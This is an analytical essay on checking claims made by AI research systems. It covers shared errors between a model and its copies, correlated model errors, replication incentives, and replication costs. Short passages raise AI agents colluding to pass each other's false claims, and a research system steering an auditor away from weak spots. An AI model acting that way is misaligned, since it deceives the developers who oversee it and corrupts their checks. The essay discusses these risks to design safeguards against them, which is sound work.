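The cheapest way for an AI developer to replicate a claim is often to run a copy of the system that made it. But the copy may share the mistake that produced a false claim, and then it will confirm the claim for the same reason the original system made it.

A replicator is independent of an author if the author's mistakes don't make the replicator more likely to pass a false claim. A copy of the author may not be independent even in a fresh session or on a different computer, because the two can share errors through their weights, training data, software or judge.

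### Four ways to share an error

A copy of a model has the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. If training has left the model treating a certain statistical test as suitable for small samples when it isn't, the original will use that test and the copy will accept it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that when models checked answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if the answer was its own. This held even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general.

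Models with different weights may still have learned from many of the same web pages, books and papers, and picked up the same misconceptions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers proposed similar scientific hypotheses. Shared training data may explain the similarity.

Errors can also come from a shared scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. If the scaffold loads the wrong data file, any model that uses it will analyze the wrong data. The scaffold can also greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce social science results without the original code, and GPT-5.4 did best of all in one scaffold and worst on most measures in another.

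Finally, one judge may still assess very different replicators, as in the ICML 2026 challenge, and the results can depend heavily on which judge is used. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that a second judge passed twice as many submissions as the official one, although both ranked the agents' makers in the same order.

### What a shared error does to the thousand claims

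In the example of 300 true claims and 700 false ones, suppose that 40 percent of the false claims rest on an error that a copy repeats. All 280 pass replication. The other 420 false claims pass 5 percent of the time, which adds 21, so the developer rewards 301 false claims. True claims pass 90 percent of the time, so it also rewards 270 true ones. Only 47 percent of the rewarded claims are true.

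| Checks a claim must pass | True claims paid | False claims paid | Share of paid claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 270 | 301 | 47% |
| Two copies | 243 | 281 | 46% |
| One independent replicator | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| One copy and one independent replicator | 243 | 15 | 94% |
| Two independent replicators | 243 | 2 | 99% |

A second copy removes 27 true claims and only 20 false ones, so it slightly lowers the share of remaining claims that are true. A third copy would lower that share to 44 percent. A single independent replicator does far better than any number of copies.

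The table assumes that a copy repeats a shared error every time, and that all other mistakes are random and independent between checks. It also assumes that an independent replicator passes only 5 percent of false claims, including the 280 that a copy always passes. In practice a copy might notice a shared error on some attempts, and then extra copies would help more. The 40 percent figure is invented, but a much smaller share would still make a copy's check less reliable. If only 10 percent of the false claims rested on a shared error, 73 percent of the claims that passed one copy would be true.

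Training on these rewards could make the problem worse, because the system would gradually learn to make the errors that its copies cannot see.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer uses the answer that most of the programs give. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

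Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Even the worst program failed on less than 1 percent of them. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

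About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The first shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all appeared in programs from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The experiment covered one small program, so the tenfold excess is not a general rate. Still, the experiment shows that two human replicators are not necessarily independent either.

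In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

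Switching to a different agent made programs only slightly less likely to fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. When the same agent had written both, 34 of 52 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. When different agents had written them, 87 of 158 pairs did.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers more kinds of problem. The researchers had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes among five solutions. Voting achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the solutions came from a mix of models, and 24 percent when they all came from one model. Changing the prompt, such as by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference,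 so telling a copy to take a fresh approach probably won't make it independent.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

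Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a rather low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. But it makes little difference to a developer whether two models share an error because of their training or because the question is misleading, since the false claim passes in both cases.

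Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82 percent of the questions, because both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If they agree on 91 percent instead, their similarity is 0.5, because they exceed 82 percent by 9 points out of a possible 18. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each possible answer.

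Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike.

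Adding judges whose errors are correlated therefore helps less than adding independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes a panel is worth as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With *r* = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous statements.

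In all three studies, the models relied mainly on their existing knowledge. A replicator that runs an experiment also gets external evidence, which should expose some errors that its knowledge alone would not. How many errors it exposes depends on how much of the author's experiment the replicator reuses.

### Tests on research papers

Researchers have begun to measure how much models differ in the errors they find in scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them. Running the same model again found no more, but pooling the results of every system raised the total to 93. The seven errors every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.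 Litvak checked only some of the errors and matches by hand, so small differences mean little.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. Eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, together found 645 of the issues, and all 11 missed the other 72.

These were reviews, not replications, and a system can miss an error because it is weak, not only because it shares a blind spot. But they suggest that a copy adds little when the original systematically misses something, that other models add more, and that all of the models may miss about 7 to 10 percent of errors.

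### Shared error and deliberate agreement

In all these studies, models could fail together without any intention to mislead. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside deliberate sabotage and consider AI systems doing research on how to keep AI aligned with human intentions. They argue that shared weights, training data and training methods could still lead these systems to make the same undetected errors. A developer might then count many agreeing results as strong evidence when they all depend on one mistake.

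Two agents might also deliberately pass each other's claims because both gain from it, even if one of them detects that a claim is false. A developer can discourage this by hiding who made each claim and by rewarding the replicator as much for a well-supported failure to replicate as for a success. Neither measure corrects a mistake that the replicator makes without detecting it.

The same two measures can help tell the problems apart. If a copy passes fewer false claims when their author is hidden, or when it gains nothing by passing them, favoritism or deliberate agreement was probably part of the cause. If nothing changes, shared error is more likely. The test is imperfect because models can sometimes recognize an author from subtle clues, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

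### Making the replicator more independent

The easiest remedy is to use a model from a different family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, using models to filter answers. Accuracy improved least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked those of a related model, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

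Brand names are still a poor guide to whether two models make independent errors. When models labeled products in *SynthAVE* (2026), their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Nogueira and colleagues found that some pairs of models failed together much less often than others. A developer should therefore measure how often models fail together on tasks like its own, and choose a replicator that shares few failures with the original system.

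The developer can also give the replicator only the text of the claim and make it write its own code. The replicator then inherits no bugs, but a copy may still write the same bug again, as the programs with the wrong circle did. A copy may also guess missing details the same way the author did, which makes an incomplete description seem complete. More true claims will also fail to replicate, since agents did worst in RECLAIM when they had to write the code themselves.

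New data can expose a lucky sample or mislabeled images, but not a misinterpretation shared by the original system and its copy. Suppose a hospital's X-rays carry a mark showing which machine took them, and sicker patients usually go to one machine. A model could appear to detect disease by reading the mark. The result would hold on new images from the same hospital, and if the original system overlooked the mark, its copy probably would too.

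People and physical measurements offer more independence. When a chemist weighs the product of a reaction, the reading on the balance doesn't depend on a model's judgment. People make mistakes too, but often different ones from a model's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, coding and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, so they complemented the human reviewers. People are too slow and expensive to check every claim, but they could check a random sample of the claims that copies have passed.

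### Estimating the shared-error rate

A developer that mixes in known false claims to test its checks can also use them to measure how often a copy repeats the author's errors. Researchers already test AI auditors this way. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from an AI system's research report, corrupted 25, and gave auditors all 50 along with the system's code and data. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that also includes clean papers, to measure false alarms.

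Suppose the developer adds 100 false claims and a copy passes 43 of them. If false claims without a shared error pass 5 percent of the time, the shared-error rate is (0.43 − 0.05)/0.95, or 40 percent. The developer can confirm that the errors are systematic by having a second copy check the same claims. If the copies erred independently, only about 18 claims would pass both. If 40 pass both, the copies are repeating the same errors. The estimate is rough because, with 100 claims, a pass rate of 43 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points.

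The choice of false claims matters more than the number. Litvak warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and a person inventing errors will probably not think of those the system cannot detect. A better source is the system's own past claims that an independent replicator has refuted. The developer should keep these claims out of training, or the system could learn to recognize them.

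### What copies are good for

A copy can still catch many false claims. It can find a number taken from the wrong table, or rerun an experiment and show that the result depended on a lucky seed. A developer can also run thousands of copies at once. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents, though running the experiments would cost more.

Copies also do not behave identically. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on a data analysis task and found that even the same model with the same settings could produce different results. If a claim depends on an arbitrary choice the author made, a copy may choose differently and reveal the problem.

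Ron and colleagues' experiment shows how repeated attempts can remove unusual errors and leave the common ones. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs. When the researchers grouped programs in threes and took each group's majority answer, the worst group failed on only 419. Voting removed failures unique to one program in a group, but not those that two of the three shared.

Copies therefore make a sensible first check. In the example, a copy would reject 429 of the 1,000 claims, and the developer would send the remaining 571 to an independent replicator. Of the claims that passed both checks, 94 percent would be true, compared with 89 percent if the independent replicator had checked all 1,000. The extra check would wrongly withhold credit from another 27 true claims, but the developer would pay for 43 percent fewer independent replications.

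## Original authors and replicators: who takes part and what they are rewarded for

An independent replicator is less likely to repeat the original authors' mistakes, but also knows less about how to run the experiment. Authors often know details that aren't in the paper, and a fair test may depend on those details. Authors also want the claim to replicate, especially if their credit depends on it. Some replicators have a stake too, because they gain more from a failed replication than from a successful one.

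### What authors know

In 2013 the cancer biologist Mina Bissell warned in *Nature* that the push for replication could damage careful scientists and stop promising research. Members of her own laboratory often needed months, and sometimes a year, to repeat its earlier experiments. Some cells are so sensitive that a slight change in their surroundings, which a newcomer might not notice, alters the result. Bissell wanted replicators who run into trouble to consult the authors and, if that fails, to visit the original laboratory or invite someone from it, at the replicators' expense.

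The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Replication backlash* that authors should publish everything a stranger would need to repeat the study, including videos of the procedure. If a result appears only under conditions that nobody has written down, other scientists will struggle to use it. Gelman also noted that the referees who accept a paper don't visit the laboratory either, so it is odd to trust their approval and dismiss a failed replication. A commenter on the post objected that some laboratory skill can't be written down, just as a recipe can't fully describe the right texture of a dish.

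Gelman's answer works better for AI research systems than for cell biology, because a system's logs can record every command it ran. Delaying the reward also gives original authors more reason to help replicators. An author who has already been rewarded gains little by helping, and some authors whose work was being replicated in a large cancer biology project gave no help at all. If the reward comes only after replication, an author who doesn't help risks getting nothing.

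### Many Labs 4

Two large psychology projects tested whether expert advice makes replications more successful. The first, *Many Labs 4* by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, tried to replicate a 1994 finding from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by defending their culture's values. In the original study, Americans who had just thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

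The project recruited 21 laboratories in the United States and randomly assigned about half of them to follow a protocol developed with several of the original authors. The others designed their own replications from the published paper and could not ask experts for advice. In the final article, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) analyzed 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Neither group of laboratories found the effect, so the project could not show whether the original authors' advice helped. One original author had said beforehand that they would not run the study around the 2016 presidential election.

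A dispute followed over which participants to count. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, who co-wrote the 1994 study, argued that the project had broken its own registered plan by including laboratories with fewer than 40 participants per condition. Without those laboratories, they found a significant effect. The final article instead excluded 566 people whose data some laboratories had collected before the plan was registered.

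In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalyzed the data under every combination of the proposed exclusion rules, which produced 45 datasets. Only two favored the effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, which is very weak evidence. The critics' preferred datasets contained 225 to 699 people, too few to settle the question. With almost everyone included, the evidence favored no effect by about 10 to 1.

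The claim therefore remains unsupported even with the critics' exclusions. But if credit had depended on a significant result, the choice of exclusions could have determined whether it was given, and both sides believed that the registered plan supported them. A developer could avoid this by having the replicator write the exclusion rules as code and run it on invented data before the experiment starts.

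The failure also concerned only one of the theory's claims. In a later *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants confirmed another claim, that experimenters can prompt people to have death-related thoughts. An author who loses credit for the first claim should still be able to keep credit for the second.

### The Gilbert exchange and Many Labs 5

The second project grew out of a dispute over the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which reported in 2015 that 36 of 97 positive findings had replicated. In 2016 Daniel Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson argued that many of the replications had been unfaithful to the original studies. They noted that about 60 percent of the replications that the original authors had endorsed in advance succeeded, compared with about 15 percent of the others. Members of the Reproducibility Project replied that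 this was only a correlation, since authors who doubted their own findings might have been less willing to endorse a test of them.

Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested the disagreement experimentally in *Many Labs 5*. They chose ten studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication plan, concerns the 2015 project had not resolved. Only one of the ten had replicated. For each study, the researchers reran the 2015 protocol alongside a version revised through peer review, by the original authors where they were willing. One 2015 protocol had asked participants to imagine a conflict over an employee's honeymoon leave. The revised version described a student whose roommate wanted them to move out, which the researchers expected student participants to relate to more easily.

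The two sets of replications involved 13,955 participants at 59 sites. The table gives the median effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship.

| Study | Median correlation | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 | 10 of 10 |
| 2015 replications | 0.11 | 1 of 10 |
| 2015 protocols, run again with more people | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| Revised protocols | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |

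On average, the revision raised the correlation by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. The two significant results are only weak evidence that expert review helped, because the revised protocol did significantly better than the old one in just one of them, the study with the roommate. Even there, the effect was 67 percent smaller than the original.

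These results are evidence against the idea that poor design explained most of the ten failures. They are weaker evidence on whether expertise matters in general because, as Ebersole and colleagues point out, the 2015 teams had already used original materials and sought authors' comments, so the study compared careful protocols with more carefully reviewed ones. Advice also can't make a false claim replicate unless it makes the test invalid. Authors' help may still matter in machine learning, as Raff's results suggest.

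### Authors and an AI auditor

The reproducibility check at the STAI-X 2026 conference gave authors a more limited role. For each table and figure, the authors stated which script produced it, what output to expect, how long the run would take and how much of the result their files could reproduce. An AI agent started its check from these statements, and human reviewers decided which of the problems it reported to send to the authors.

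The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten of the 36 papers, including nine in a single paper. Fourteen of the issues involved missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue. In six cases the agent recommended closing an issue because the team had supplied the missing code, although nobody had fully reproduced the result. A developer should not release credit just because a team has supplied its code, since that only makes a check possible.

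To see how much the authors' statements mattered, Dong and colleagues audited the same ten papers again, three times with the completed forms and three times with blank ones. The agent called for action by the authors in 68 of 117 assessments with the completed forms and 84 of 117 with the blank ones. Some of the difference probably reflects misunderstandings that the authors' explanations prevented, but without an answer key to check against, some of it could also be real problems that the agent stopped looking for.

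In at least one case, the authors' instructions affected what the audit found. The completed form told the agent to build a table from saved results, and it did so in all three audits. With a blank form, one agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An AI research system rewarded for passing audits could learn to write instructions that steer the auditor away from weak spots. It would be safer to have one agent examine the code without the author's guidance, and then let the author respond to the findings.

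### What replicators gain from each result

Romero argues in *Who Should Do Replication Labor?* that replicators should have no stake in whether a claim is true. Original authors do have a stake, yet a review that Romero cites found that 53 percent of replications in psychology came from teams that included at least one original author. Those replications succeeded more often than replications by other teams.

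Outside replicators can be biased in the opposite direction, toward finding that a result fails. Journals reward novelty, and a replication that confirms a well-known result tells readers little they didn't already believe. A failed replication is more newsworthy, and the replicator can claim to be the first to prove a famous scientist wrong. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Mauricio Romero have described the same incentive in economics. Because this incentive exists only for famous claims, it also leaves most of the literature unchecked.

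Even a failed replication may bring the replicator little reward. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who found that the baseline a new training method had beaten was badly tuned. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing that the field would not value one. Schaeffer and colleagues want machine learning conferences to create a track for refutations, with the criticized authors taking part in the review. Their argument relies partly on anecdotes. A track that publishes only refutations would also give replicators another reason to prefer failed replications.

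A replicator who wants a finding to fail has many ways to get that result. In 2019 Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien reanalyzed data from a dispute over whether asking people about "being a voter" rather than "voting" increases turnout. They showed that ordinary choices in design and analysis could make the effect appear not to replicate when the data supported it. Registering the plan in advance does not fully solve this, because a replicator can register a poor test, such as one held during an election that hardly anyone cares about. Bryan also had a stake in the dispute, since he co-wrote the original voter study.

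### Paying for success, failure or both

If a developer rewards the replicator only when a claim passes, the replicator can repeat the check until it does. If a false claim has a 5 percent chance of passing one check, it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. In the example with 700 false claims, about 280 could earn credit this way. The checkers at *Organic Syntheses* have a mild version of this incentive, since they become co-authors only if the journal publishes the procedure.

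If the developer rewards the replicator only when a claim fails, the replicator can repeat the check until it does. A true claim that passes 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so about 195 of the 300 true claims could lose their credit. With less effort, the replicator could run a single experiment too small to detect an effect.

Paying replicators the same whether or not a claim replicates removes these temptations, but a replicator still earns as much for careless work as for careful work. Carelessness in a laboratory usually adds noise and makes a true effect harder to find, whereas in computational work it can produce false successes, because the easiest way to match a paper's number is to copy it. A replicator who reported that all 1,000 claims in the example had failed, without running anything, would be right 70 percent of the time.

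The ICML 2026 challenge did not pay for inconclusive results. Paying for them would remove the pressure to exaggerate, but reporting "inconclusive" would become the easiest way to collect a fee. The developer would therefore have to check the replicator's work as well as the verdict.

Suppose a replicator earns $100 for a check that costs $60 to do properly, so skipping the work saves $60. If the developer inspects one check in ten and always recognizes skipped work, honest work pays better only if being caught costs the replicator more than $600 in lost fees or future contracts. Inspecting half of the checks would lower that figure to $120. The developer also mixes in claims known to be true, which would expose a replicator who reports that every claim failed to replicate.

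### Professionals and volunteers

Romero compares five ways to organize replication, mainly for laboratory psychology. The table summarizes two of the questions he asks of each.

| Who replicates | Stake in the result | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | They want success | Yes, if journals require it |
| Researchers who want to build on the claim | They usually want success | Yes, if journals require it |
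| Students, during their training | Little, if their own research doesn't depend on the claim | Yes, if every program requires it |
| Groups of volunteer laboratories | Possibly some, since laboratories choose whether to join | Doubtful, since many people share the credit |
| Professional replicators | None, if their careers don't depend on the verdict | Yes, with steady funding |

Romero favors the last option, in which universities would create permanent posts for researchers who mainly check other people's findings, with the same pay and prospects as other professors. Promotion would depend on the quality of their checks and the importance of the claims they chose, not on how often those claims passed or failed. Rewarding either result would lead replicators to choose well-tested claims whose results they could predict.

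This proposal addresses incentives directly, but Romero reports no trial of it. Colleagues might treat the replication posts as second-class, and some of the money would come out of new research. If authors chose which professional replicators to hire, the replicators could also have a financial reason to confirm claims, since a firm that reported too many failures might lose customers. The developer should therefore assign the replicator, preferably at random from a qualified group.

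Volunteers can do excellent work, as *Many Labs 5* showed, but that project needed 59 sites to test ten findings. The ICML challenge covered far more papers, but some of its tests were very superficial. Volunteers also choose what to check, while a developer that withholds credit needs someone to check the dull claims too. Paid replicators seem better suited to that routine work, while volunteer groups seem better suited to occasional large tests of important or disputed claims.

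### The author's role when credit is at stake

Original authors can contribute most before a replication begins, when they don't know the result. In *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, Lakens (2022) argues that a failed replication is especially informative when the original authors have approved the test, because they can't easily blame the design afterward. Lakens took part in one such study, which tested the claim that people respond faster when their movement matches the direction described in a sentence. The team, including the original authors, agreed beforehand that a difference of less than 50 milliseconds would be negligible. The typical effect among 903 native English speakers was close to zero.

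A developer could use the same procedure. The author would give the replicator the materials, comment on the plan and state what result would count against the claim. Someone with no stake would settle disagreements, because an author with a veto could insist on an easy test. The replicator would then run the check without the author, and a third party would apply the agreed rule to the result.

The *Many Labs* projects give no evidence that the author's comments would help more true claims pass. A developer could test this by having replicators check claims already known to be true, half with the author's advice and half without. If the pass rates were the same, the developer could drop the consultation for routine claims.

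## What replication costs and which claims to spend it on

Outside machine learning, a replicator may need animals, cells or volunteers, and one replication can take years and cost tens of thousands of dollars. So funders can pay to check only a small share of claims. Someone has to choose which ones, and if credit depends on the checks, that choice also affects who gets credit.

### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

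The best-documented costs come from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

Most of the abandoned experiments were dropped before any laboratory work began. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to write a protocol without asking the authors for details. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments, but for 32 percent they gave no help or never replied. The team dropped 83 experiments after these exchanges and others while preparing protocols for peer review, leaving 87 with an approved protocol.

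The team started 76 of these experiments. Two-thirds needed changes to the approved protocol, and the team could make all the changes in only 41 percent of those cases. One experiment, on brain tumors, required at least 80 percent of the cells to express an added gene. The replicators tried new cells, new genetic material and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached that level and stopped as costs rose, having spent the money without testing the claim. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, work on four of the papers ended without any experimental result.

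The whole process took an average of 197 weeks, or almost four years. The experiments themselves took 90 weeks, and the rest went to design, preparation, writing and two rounds of peer review. In one case, the original authors offered to share a piece of DNA, but after more than a year there was still no transfer agreement, so the team remade it. If authors handed over their protocols and materials at submission, replicators could save some of this time, but probably not much of the 90 weeks.

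Costs rose as well. Grens reports in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the organizers first expected to pay $25,000 to $35,000 per study. When the figure approached $40,000, they cut their target from 50 papers to 37. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. At that price, the 50 completed experiments cost $2.65 million in total, or about $115,000 for each of the 23 papers.

### Other projects and public funding

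*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that SCORE's replication teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Because the teams chose papers they could feasibly replicate, psychology made up 25 percent of the eligible papers but 35 percent of those the teams finished.

Public money for replication has been scarce. In 2016 the Dutch research funder NWO set aside €3 million over three years for replication. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) reports that NWO could fund only about 10 percent of the proposals each year, although reviewers had rated many of the others highly.

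The 2024 US federal budget required the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund replication studies. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* welcomed the resulting program but criticized its limit of $50,000 per study. Applicants also had to give a contractor their protocols and materials almost immediately, so in practice they could apply only to have their own work replicated. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), a presentation to an advisory council, lists results of the agency's earlier efforts, including eight replication projects completed by one contractor.

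In the same presentation, NIH asked the council to approve a much larger program. The proposal, *R3PEATS* (2026), would spend $161.7 million between fiscal years 2027 and 2031, including $74.4 million on four replication centers. In January, NIH had proposed $175 million, with $100 million for the centers. Council members worried that the first version would replicate only a small group of studies, so NIH added small awards for other laboratories to repeat and extend earlier work.

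At $53,000 per experiment, $74.4 million would pay for about 1,400 experiments. The real number would be lower, because the centers would spend their first year planning and would also develop methods for other scientists to use. The $74.4 million also depends on available funds. In the meantime, NIH's *Enhancing Scientific Rigor, Transparency and Replicability* (2026) invites applications on the subject but offers no dedicated funding.

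### The value of one replication

Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being false, and people will lose an amount *H* if they rely on it and it is false. A check costs *c* and reveals a false claim with probability *d*. The check prevents the loss only if the claim is false and the check reveals it, so its expected value is

value = *p* × *d* × *H* − *c*

Suppose a cancer experiment costs $53,000 to repeat, its claim has a 50 percent chance of being false, and a false claim would fail the replication 95 percent of the time. Repeating the experiment is worthwhile if relying on the false claim would waste more than about $112,000. A few months of follow-up work by a small team could cost that much, and Errington and colleagues suggest that $53,000 may be small compared with the money wasted on findings that don't hold up. If the claim has only a 5 percent chance of being false, the potential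 waste has to exceed about $1.1 million.

Checks also do harm when true claims fail them, because people may abandon something useful. If a true claim fails with probability *a* and abandoning it would lose *L*, the developer should subtract (1 − *p*) × *a* × *L*. This amount is largest for claims that are probably true and very useful. *H* also depends on what people already believe, since few people will rely on a claim they expect to be false.

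With a fixed budget, a developer should choose the claims whose replication is expected to prevent the most harm per dollar, *p* × *d* × *H*/*c*. These quantities are hard to estimate for thousands of claims, so researchers have looked for substitutes that are easier to measure.

### Isager and colleagues' replication value

Isager and colleagues define a claim's replication value as the most benefit that anyone could expect from replicating it. This depends on how much it matters to be right about the claim and how uncertain the claim is. In a later paper, Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, propose a way to estimate it:

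replication value = citations/(age in years + 1) × 1/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of participants in the original study. A five-year-old paper with 120 citations and 100 participants scores 20 × 0.1, or 2. With 400 participants it would score 1. Citations stand in for *H*, because scientists often cite work they are building on. Sample size stands in for *p*, because small studies give less precise estimates.

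The formula leaves out the cost of a replication and its chance of revealing an error. Isager and colleagues consider these in the third step of a four-step procedure. A funder lists the candidates, calculates their scores, looks closely at what replicating the highest-scoring ones would cost and how much it could reduce the uncertainty, and then chooses.

The formula gave a median score of 1.01 to psychology studies that researchers had chosen to replicate, compared with 0.22 for a large sample of other studies. So it roughly matches researchers' choices, but those choices may have been poor. Isager and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't recommend using the formula without further validation.

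Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, compared the formula's scores with their earlier assessments of which studies most needed replication. In one set of 57 results, the eight they had recommended had a median score of 0.42, while the others had a median of 0.88. In another set, the two medians were equal. The scores had almost no correlation with a measure of the strength of the statistical evidence. Neither method is known to be correct, but a funder who used the formula as a first filter would have discarded many of the studies the researchers recommended.

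Bekkers (2025), in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, rejects both substitutes, citation counts and sample size. Authors and journals can inflate citation counts, which are also a poor measure of the harm a false claim could do outside science. A small sample may be reasonable if the researcher had grounds to expect a large effect. Bekkers also cites evidence that papers attract more citations if they fail to replicate, and warns that selecting claims by citations would therefore produce failed replications for years to come. That would help a developer who is trying to find false claims, but the failure rate among the selected claims would overstate the rate among all claims.

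A more basic problem with using the formula to decide credit is that new claims from an AI research system have no citations, so they score zero however important they are. The developer needs to estimate a claim's importance before anyone has used it.

### Choosing 200 claims out of 1,000

Suppose a developer can afford to check 200 of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, of which 700 are false. It sorts them by how much harm a false one would do. These numbers are invented:

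| Type of claim | Number | Share false | Harm if false | Expected harm per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 200 | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Moderate | 200 | 70% | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| Minor | 200 | 95% | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| Trivial | 400 | 82.5% | $5,000 | $4,125 |

As before, 95 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones fail the check. The developer could choose the most important claims, the most doubtful ones, the ones with the highest expected harm, or 200 at random. All checks cost the same, so ranking claims by expected harm gives the same order as ranking them by expected value.

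| Rule | Claims checked | False claims found | Harm prevented | True claims failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Major | 38 | $3.8 million | 16 |
| Doubt | Minor | 181 | $1.8 million | 1 |
| Expected value | Moderate | 133 | $8.0 million | 6 |
| Lot | Random mix | 133 | $3.0 million | 6 |

Choosing by doubt finds the most errors but prevents the least harm, even less than choosing by lottery. Choosing by expected value prevents half of the possible harm with a fifth of the checks. It finds the same number of errors as the lottery, but the errors it finds are much more harmful on average.

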